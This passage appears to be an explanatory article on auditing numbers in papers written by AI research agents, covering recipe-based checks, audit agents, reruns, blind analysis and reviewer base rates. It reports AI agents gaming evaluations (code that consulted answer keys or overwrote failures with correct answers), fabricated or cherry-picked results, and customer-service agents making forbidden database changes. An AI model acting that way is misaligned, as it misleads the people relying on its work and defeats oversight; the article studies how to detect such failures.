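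The checker and the model work well together. The team compared them on 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods. Both accepted the same 52, of which 51 were traceable. The team suggests letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for a person to review.

Software that compares texts by meaning did worse than the checker's plain word matching. At the same precision, it certified 21 of the 129 numbers, while the checker certified 57. In a results file, the names of a mean and a standard deviation can differ by a single short word, and "tuned-neutral" and "tuned-pressure" also differ by only one word. A comparison of overall meaning could easily confuse such names.

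The language model that judged the whole papers checked far fewer numbers. Only about 2.4 of its criteria per paper concerned tracing numbers, so it looked mainly at headline results. This may explain why Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well with the judge although the checker certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra (the last figure comes from four papers). The checker recognised traceable numbers from GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents at about the same rate, so file formats probably don't explain the gap.

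The figure of 21 papers out of 135 also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the papers by the same criteria and passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of those 30. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models.

### Recomputing a number from its recipe

Searching for a number's source is difficult because the checker has to guess what the writer meant. Nguyen and Bagci avoid the guess by having the writing agent state the source. In their system, PaperAnchor, the agent attaches a recipe to each number it adds or changes. For the tuned model's rate under pressure, the recipe could be:

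    @source("tuned_pressure",
            means="deception rate (%), tuned model, pressure prompt")
    def tuned_pressure():
        rows = load("results/answers.json")
        xs = [r["deceptive"] for r in rows
              if r["condition"] == "tuned-pressure"]
        return 100 * sum(xs) / len(xs)

PaperAnchor runs the recipe and applies three rules. The result has to round to the printed number. The recipe has to read raw data that was there when the session began and has not changed since, so the agent can't write a file and then cite it. And the recipe may neither contain the printed number nor round anything itself. If *r* is the recipe's result, *v* the printed value and *d* its number of decimals, the rule for the value is

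|*r* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For a printed 40.0%, the recipe must return something between 39.95 and 40.05.

Nguyen and Bagci compared this method with its alternatives on 300 numbers, drawn at random from those that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, audited all 300 from the raw data, and people recomputed 122 of them by hand. The hand check found 16 errors:

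| Check | Errors caught (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of stored values | 3 | 8 |
| Recomputing the recipe | 14 | 27 |
| Audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Recomputing, plus the Opus audit | 16 | 31 |

The false alarms are given as counts rather than rates because the 122 numbers included many that recomputing had already flagged. Among the 193 numbers marked correct in both audits, recomputing flagged 24 and lookup flagged 22. Lookup did badly because the agents mostly calculated new results that weren't stored in any file. It flagged many of these results when they were correct, and it accepted wrong values that resembled a stored one.

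Most of the errors were small slips, such as printing −3.05 as −3.0. In one, the agent reported 48 successful episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24. Both audits agreed that a number was wrong in only about 4% of the 300 cases, far below the share of unsupported numbers in *Into the Unknown*. The tasks were different, though. Nguyen and Bagci's agents revised papers about finished experiments with the data in front of them, while the agents in the benchmark ran long projects of their own and then had to remember which result was which.

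### When the check runs

In many automated systems, an agent writes a paper and a model reviews it over several rounds. Nguyen and Bagci tested whether the reviewer's score would lead the agent to correct its numbers. They altered five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews mentioned at least one of the wrong values, but the score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the reviewing model. When the same model reviewed an unaltered paper twice, its scores differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points. An agent that keeps a revision only when the score rises therefore has little reason to correct a number.

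An automatic check works much better, as Nguyen and Bagci's trial with 138 errors planted in 24 papers showed. Two-thirds of the errors made the paper's own method look better, by 6 to 13%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised every paper once in response to a review:

| How the check ran | Errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool, with its rules in the prompt | 2.96 | 6.6 |
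| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit after the session, then a second revision | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of any edit that fails | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

The random refusals were a control to test whether an agent corrects errors simply because something has slowed it down. They had little effect. A message with the correct value worked as well as refusing the edit and took fewer than half as many turns. With the automatic check, the agent corrected all 96 flattering errors even when the prompt said that no headline result should become less favorable.

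With the optional tool, Sonnet left about half of the errors in place, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven, and Opus left none in the eight papers it revised. Neither Haiku nor Opus was run without any check, so their better results may not be due to the tool.

Recipes also led Sonnet to add fewer new numbers, 10 to 13 per paper instead of about 31. The reduction is probably worthwhile for a results section, but an agent could also leave out a useful comparison because supporting it takes more work.

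In an earlier pilot that came closer to testing misattribution, Nguyen and Bagci planted 36 errors in six papers. A third of the errors were swaps with another value from the same paper. The agent corrected 11 of the 36 when the rule was only in the prompt, and all 36 when checking was automatic. The check can catch a number copied from the wrong cell, as long as the recipe still points to the right cell.

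### A recipe that reads the wrong condition

If the recipe itself is wrong, the check can approve the error. Suppose the agent means to report the tuned model under pressure but selects these rows:

    xs = [r["deceptive"] for r in rows
          if r["condition"] == "tuned-neutral"]

The recipe returns 10.0, and the agent writes that the tuned model deceived in 10.0% of cases under pressure. The value matches, the data is real, and the recipe contains no typed-in result, so the number passes all three rules every time anyone reruns the recipe. In both the optional-tool and automatic versions, the planted errors were in numbers whose recipes were correct, so the perfect scores do not apply to errors in the recipe itself.

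The two errors that recomputing missed in the hand-checked sample were of this general kind. In one, the paper described 12 distinct data series, but the recipe counted 14 because it included variants. In the other, the recipe divided by the wrong total. Neither involved a wrong condition, but some recipes in an earlier audit did. The auditing model in that audit could read the recipes while it looked for errors, and it reported 40. A later audit without the recipes disagreed with 17 of them. In about ten of those 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that computed something else, such as the result for the wrong baseline or a neighbouring condition.

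An auditor should therefore work out each number from the sentence and the raw data before looking at the recipe. As a second check, the auditor can compare the line describing what the recipe "means" with both the sentence and the code. In the example above, the description would still read "pressure prompt" while the code selects "tuned-neutral". A program could catch that mismatch if every recipe had to include the condition's exact name from the plan.

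It's safer still if the agent doesn't type condition names into a results table. If a script builds each row from one record, the label and the number come from the same place, so they can't be mismatched when the table is written. But the agent can still describe the table wrongly in the text, and the script will print any label that was already wrong in the file.

Meng and colleagues' research system, also called ScientistOne, has the same weakness. Its writing model links each number to a line in the experiment's log, and a program checks that the two agree. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". But the writing model chooses the line, so a number from the wrong condition passes if it is linked to that condition's result. The check also allows a difference of 5%, so a printed 40% would pass against a logged result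 of 39%.

### Audits that rerun the experiment

An audit agent can read and rerun the code as well as check the stored results. In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Code do this for 144 AI-written papers, including submissions to Agents4Science. The agent lists each numerical result and figure, compares it with the code and logs, and reruns the experiment if the comparison is inconclusive. Of 6,978 claims, it judged 50% verified, 29% impossible to verify and 21% fabricated.

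FabScore's "fabricated" label covers any mismatch between paper, code and results, so it includes honest mistakes. In most of these cases, the experiment in the code differed from the one in the paper, often because the agent had used simulated or fixed values instead of a real component. Only 206 claims, or 3%, were categorized as wrong results, and 86% of those contradicted a stored log or file. Misattributed numbers would belong in this category, but the study doesn't count how many of the wrong results came from another run. The 3% may also understate reporting errors, because a claim with several faults is counted only under the earliest one. If the code departs from the paper and the agent also copies the wrong number, FabScore records only the fault in the experiment.

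Human experts reviewed 144 of the mismatches that FabScore found in 30 papers and confirmed 142. They did not look for mismatches that FabScore had missed, so their review measures its precision but not how many errors it fails to catch. On the Agents4Science papers, model reviewers missed more than 85% of FabScore's detections, mainly because they read the text and not the code.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why an auditor needs to read the code as well as run it. Reading the code can show that a method exists, but not that it produced the reported result. An auditor who only runs the code might reproduce the result without learning whether the code does what the paper describes. Their system, ReAgent, therefore links each claim to the relevant code before it runs anything. It is allowed to fix a broken file path but not to change the method.

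Rerunning an experiment is also often impossible. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects by research agents and had to set aside 92, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In the deception experiment, an auditor without the adapter file could not test the 40% figure. With the file, the auditor might get 40% where the paper reports 10%, because the adapter now loads. But if the script requests the base model by mistake, the rerun will give about 10% again and appear to confirm the paper.

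Even a number from the right run can be used to support the opposite of what it shows. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, a paper by a system called DeepScientist presented a cost, where lower is better, as a score where higher is better. The baseline's cost of 1,035.1 therefore looked like the best result when it was the worst. The number was real and correctly labeled, but the comparison was reversed, as it would be if the conditions had been swapped. To catch this error, a check has to account for whether higher or lower is better, so the plan should state this for every metric.

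## Review of experiments by AI models and people

Most of the checks so far are programs with a fixed question to answer. A reviewer, whether a person or a language model, can look for faults that nobody listed in advance, but only in the material available. This table takes three errors from earlier sections and assumes that the reviewer is careful:

| What the reviewer has | Script never requests the adapter | Analysis reverses the group codes | Agent copies a number from the wrong cell |
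|---|---|---|---|
| The design | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| The paper | Invisible | Invisible | Visible if the paper contradicts itself |
| The code and logs | Visible if the log includes each request | Visible in the script | Visible |
| A fresh run from the plan | Visible as a different result | Visible as a different result | Visible as a different result |

The cost rises down the table. Reading a design takes minutes, while a fresh run can cost as much as the original experiment.

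### Reviewing the design

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell a sound machine-learning experiment from a flawed one before anyone runs it. The team started with 981 papers that three leading conferences had selected for talks or other special attention. Language models turned experiments from these papers into proposals, typically about 1,050 words long, then made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text. The team removed the pairs that several models found easy, leaving 1,858.

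Each model saw every pair of designs twice, once in each order, and had to pick the sounder one. It got credit for a pair only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

About a fifth of the flaws (20.5%) were confounded comparisons. In the deception experiment, the flawed version might add a sentence that sounds careful: "Following each developer's recommendation, the base model runs at temperature 0.3 and the tuned model at 1.0." Any difference in deception between the two models could then be due to temperature instead of tuning.

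Details in the proposals often misled the models. One model preferred a design whose image captions leaked information about the right answers, because the proposal disclosed the leak and the sound version was less specific. Other models accepted a flaw because it was common practice, or repeated the proposal's justification for it.

The models' choices also depended on the order of the two designs. When a model chose correctly in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its choice in 871 of the 1,858 pairs (47%) when the order changed. In 92% of those 871 pairs, it identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered when it chose correctly, but still preferred the flawed design in the other order.

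A reviewer normally sees one plan, without a sound version to compare it with. When models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 scored the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Some of the shortfall comes from the benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, based on a sample checked by graduate-level reviewers. In most of the other sampled pairs, the reviewers considered the change defensible.

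Tampered ML tests how well models review proposals. Reviewing a proposal can't catch conditions that get merged when the experiment is run, because the plan is the same either way, but it can prevent mix-ups that begin with a vague plan. On 896 of the harder pairs of designs, models did better when told that one design had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. For an alignment experiment, asking a reviewer to list every difference between the base-pressure and tuned-pressure conditions is therefore probably more useful than asking whether the design is sound.

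### Reviewing the paper

A reviewer's recall (the share of real errors it finds) and precision (the share of its warnings that are right) are measured differently. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both for a model that checks AI papers. For precision, people checked all 316 problems the model had flagged in 60 published papers. Nobody knows how many mistakes a published paper contains, so for recall the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counted how many the model found.

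Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich had AI generate 1,000 economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies, far more than people could review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced a benchmark called CRED to test which models could review them. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Finding half of the errors cost about 90 times less than a year earlier.

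The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper has several errors, as many of the agents' papers in *Into the Unknown* did. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching precision figure. They also found the models' confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding which papers can skip human review.

CRED measures recall only for errors listed in its own codebook, and a swap is hard to see in a finished paper whether or not the codebook lists it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a paper reporting that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. If the program had coded the places with the policy as 0 and those without it as 1, the regression would return −15 points with the same p-value and standard error. The numbers in the paper would all be consistent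 with each other, and a reader would need the data or the code to tell which sign was right.

Reviewers who see only the text also respond to how openly a paper admits its limits. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents wrote papers across 13 areas of computer science, and a reviewer with only the manuscript systematically favoured honest but narrow claims. In another large trial, reviewers marked papers down for honesty.

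*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, appeared on November 19, 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. It describes a twelve-week trial in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a journal that the agents founded, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly discussed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

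An objection was 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a repaired one (11/10), so an editor who received one learned almost nothing about whether the draft was broken.

### Reading the code and logs

When the journal's referees stopped working because their credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious mismatch in each between what the code did and what the submission claimed. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

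None of the three is strictly condition mixing, since the false results didn't come from another condition. The overwritten attempts come close, because the program credited a model with answers the model had not produced, and a referee with only the paper would have seen a high score.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured what a record of the work adds to a review. Their research system saves every query, report and version of the code in a structured archive, which an audit agent can search to answer questions about the project. For the test, they took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to exaggerate the results. They repeated this with five different sets of 25.

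They scored the auditors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the archive and 0.268 with the report alone. Half of the 50 claims were false, so flagging every claim as false would have scored 0.67, which is higher than the agent scored with the report alone.

The same auditor did less well on the records of two other research systems, although those records usually contained the evidence it needed. In one system's files, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model, and the auditor noticed an inflated score in only seven of nine audits. A reviewer of the deception experiment would have the same trouble if one log listed base and tuned results together without labeling them.

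People benefited from the audit agent as well. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper about proteins. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the archive and an audit agent:

| | Paper and code | Archive and audit agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

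Each group had four people, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain is hard to attribute to chance. Reports that matched nothing may still have been correct, since the paper may have had other faults. One reviewer also corrected the audit agent, which withdrew its claim of a numerical error after the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

All the planted errors were in the text, which misreported results that the archive recorded correctly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested the harder case in which the archive is wrong too. A program that traced numbers to their sources flagged every inconsistency between a report, its results file and its log, but could not detect a result that was wrong in all three. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such results, all of them fabricated, and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. An accidental mix-up may leave fewer signs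 than a fabrication, because the code does run a real experiment.

The ledger in *A Society of AI Scientists* linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every one they tested. This is good evidence that the agents copied and calculated correctly, but not that each file held the right model's results.

Some faults in an experiment cannot be detected by reading the paper. For example, a paper that reports only the best of twenty runs can be accurate in every sentence, while the other nineteen runs appear only in the logs. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, by Kasirzadeh, Ziming Luo and Nihar Shah, describes tests of two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. The systems sometimes chose easy benchmarks and looked at test data during training. The paper also examines misuse of metrics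 and the selection of favourable results after the fact.

Outside reviewers often have no logs to read. Of 24 research-agent systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% had public code but only 38% had published random seeds or records of their runs.

A language model can also miss errors that are recorded in the log. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared ways of judging customer-service agents that can change a database. In 11 conversations, an agent made a change that the rules forbade. A language model that read the transcripts passed at least ten of the 11, and a stronger model passed six. A simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11. These errors were forbidden actions, not mixed-up conditions, but checking the planned weights against the loaded ones is the same kind of comparison. Where a program can make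 that comparison, a language model's judgment of the log is a poor substitute.

### Running the experiment again

*A Society of AI Scientists* also shows that running code can reveal which of the criticisms in a written review overturn a study's main conclusion. A guest editor at the agents' journal turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of the 101 that overturned a main conclusion.

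These scripts used data that the original program had saved, so they could not expose a wrong label in the data. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a language model that reran the published code and data behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%). For 496 articles, it also wrote new code that did a calculation a different way, more than ten times faster and with about the same accuracy or better. But if the published data already had two groups reversed, as in the *JAMA* trial, new code would reverse the finding too.

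A second agent can expose that kind of error only if it starts from the written plan. In the deception experiment, it would get the plan, the 500 questions, the two prompts and the model files, but not the first agent's code or results. It would write its own program, make its own calls to the models and fill in its own four-cell table. Someone would then compare the two tables.

Suppose the first agent's adapter failed to load, so it reports 10% for the tuned model under pressure. The second agent measures about 40%. With 500 questions each, the standard error of the difference is

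√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 500) = 2.6 points

The gap of 30 points is nearly 12 standard errors. The second agent could use a tenth as many questions, 50 per condition for both models, and still detect the merge about 95% of the time. A full swap would be at least as easy to detect, since both cells would differ.

Partial mixing takes more data to detect. If the first program swapped 100 results from each cell into the other, it would report 34% for the tuned cell and 16% for the base cell, while the second agent would measure about 40% and 10%. Even with all 500 questions, the difference in the tuned cell would be statistically significant only about half the time. The difference in the base cell would be significant about four times in five, because chance variation is smaller when a rate is near zero.

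When the two programs disagree, either one could be wrong, because the second agent may be the one that forgot the adapter. Comparing the programs' final requests for the same question will usually show which is wrong within minutes.

### When two reviewers misread the same plan

Agreement between the two tables is convincing only if the two agents would have made different mistakes. For example, the plan might include the step "load the tuned adapter" when the project folder contains two, one trained on deceptive conversations and one, named "tuned-final", trained on honest conversations for comparison. If both agents load "tuned-final" by mistake, both measure about 10%, and the second result appears to confirm the first.

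AI models can miss errors in each other's work when they share blind spots. The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* had blind spots in common because many ran on the same family of models. Torres reports that Yue Shen, who took part in a protein design competition, assigned one agent to review the others. Shen found that this helped but could not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of agents in economic theory, gives the example of a faulty intermediate result that both the proposing model and the checking model accept. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) lists six ways that models' checks of their own engineering programs fail, one of which is that the checks are not independent.

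Using a model from another developer for review should help, because copies of one model tend to repeat each other's errors. In tests on general-purpose code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that combining model families uncovered more faults than running one model repeatedly, but also produced more false alarms.

Looking for the misreading before either program runs takes less work. Each agent can write out the exact request it would send for question 1 in all four conditions, including the fingerprint of the weights, and a person can then read the eight short requests. If the agents chose different adapters, the plan was ambiguous. If both chose "tuned-final", a person who knows how the adapters were trained has a good chance of noticing the mistake, but a third agent probably wouldn't.

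### Hiding the names of the conditions

In blind analysis, whoever prepares and analyses the data doesn't know which condition is which until the analysis is final. This is meant to keep expectations from influencing where people look for mistakes. An agent that expects deception to rise will search for a bug if the tuned model scores 10%, but stop searching if it scores 40%. Prism's Orchestrator used a form of blinding when it renamed the conditions A, B and C.

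For the deception experiment, a separate script would replace the four condition names with random codes and keep the key where the agent cannot read it. The agent would check for missing answers, decide which answers to exclude, test the scorer and write the analysis using only the codes. The script would restore the names after the agent saved the final version.

Hiding the condition names from the agent that analyzes the results helps catch errors that the agent could find but has no motive to look for, such as a scorer that fails on long answers. It also removes the temptation to exclude inconvenient results. It doesn't reveal whether conditions were swapped earlier, because the blinded agent sees the same four rates in either case. After the names are restored, the analysis script should compare the fingerprint on every row with the plan again, in case the key matching labels to names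 was wrong.

A reviewer can also test the labels directly by reading 20 complete transcripts, including the system prompts, with the condition names removed. The reviewer sorts them into neutral and pressure, and a script compares the answers with the recorded labels. Someone guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If every answer contradicts the recorded label, the labels are swapped, and if the reviewer finds only neutral prompts, the conditions are merged.

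The test depends on a visible difference, so it works for prompts but not for the two models. Honest answers from the base and tuned models look alike, and sorting answers by how deceptive they are would assume the result the experiment is meant to test. The made-up harbour code would solve this problem because only the tuned model can give it.

### How many warnings are real

Most of a reviewer's warnings can be false alarms even if it flags few sound experiments, because sound experiments outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 experiments (2%) have mixed-up conditions. A reviewer with 90% recall flags 18 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 980 sound experiments, it raises 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 warnings (27%) are correct.

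In general, if *p* is the share of experiments with the error, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of warnings that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The formula shows which improvements are worth most:

| Experiments with the error | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
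| 2% | 99% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 18 | 5 | 79% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The 2% is an assumption, and the last row shows how much the results depend on it. Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes the reviewer much more credible, whereas raising recall from 90% to 99% hardly changes its credibility. A recall figure such as CRED's 99% is therefore a poor guide to how a reviewer would perform in practice until someone measures its false alarms on the same kind of work.

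Tests with many planted errors make a reviewer's warnings look more reliable than they would be where errors are rare. Half of the claims in the DiscoveryAgent test were false. If the auditor's precision and recall were both 96.5%, it flagged 3.5% of the true claims. If it had the same recall and flagged the same share of true claims in a set where 2% of claims were false, about 36% of its warnings would be correct.

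If the model's mistakes were independent, having it review everything twice and keeping only the repeated warnings would leave 16 real cases and between two and three false alarms. In Im's study, however, the judging model repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, although it agreed with the benchmark's official score only 56.2% of the time. A second review by a model that consistent would clear very few of the 49 false alarms. A different kind of check is more useful, such as comparing fingerprints in the logs of the 67 flagged experiments.

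Some false alarms point to real but unimportant discrepancies. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the auditor flagged supposedly clean test items for discrepancies such as a description and a data file using different names for one column. *Theorist Toolbox* reports similar complaints about conventions, and treats each of the checking model's findings as a lead for a person to follow up. NIST, the US standards agency, found that models reviewing transcripts did best when given concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. For a reviewer looking for mixed-up conditions, these examples could include a missing adapter to flag and a harmless spelling difference to leave alone.

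### Where to spend human time

People can read everything in a small project. For their two case studies of agent-run research, Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had committed, which they describe as a sprawling set of folders. They found no significant cheating, and the agents had even dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. At half an hour per experiment, however, reading the files behind 1,000 experiments would take 500 hours. Reading only the 67 that the reviewer flagged would take about 34 hours but would miss two real cases among the other 933.

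Reviewing unfamiliar code for hours is probably a poor use of people's time. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, the four reviewers who had only the paper and code found one planted error between them. People do better with questions that depend on knowing the experiment's purpose, such as whether "RAG" should include answers from failed retrievals, or which adapter the plan means. Reading a one-page plan and eight sample requests takes perhaps 20 minutes, and it is the only point at which someone can catch a misreading that every agent shares.

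After the run, null results deserve more attention than their number suggests. A merge always produces one, apart from chance. Suppose that 2% of experiments have merged conditions and that 30% of the sound ones truly find no difference. Among all the null results, the share caused by a merge is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 6.4%

Agents tend to read too much into null results. Maier reports that 68% of the 552 null-result abstracts in *A Society of AI Scientists* presented the lack of a significant difference as proof that there was no effect. Before anyone relies on a conclusion that a training method is safe, a person should see the fingerprints of both models.

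People should spend some of their time testing the reviewer. Planting errors is a faster way to do this than checking a random sample of unflagged experiments. A person can break 50 sound experiments on purpose, by removing an adapter or swapping two labels, and mix them with unbroken ones in the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer finds 45 of the broken ones, its recall for those errors is probably between 79% and 96%. The unbroken experiments also give its false-alarm rate. If a person instead checks 100 unflagged experiments and finds no mix-up, the true rate among unflagged experiments could still be as high as 3%, which is more than the 2% assumed for all experiments before any review.
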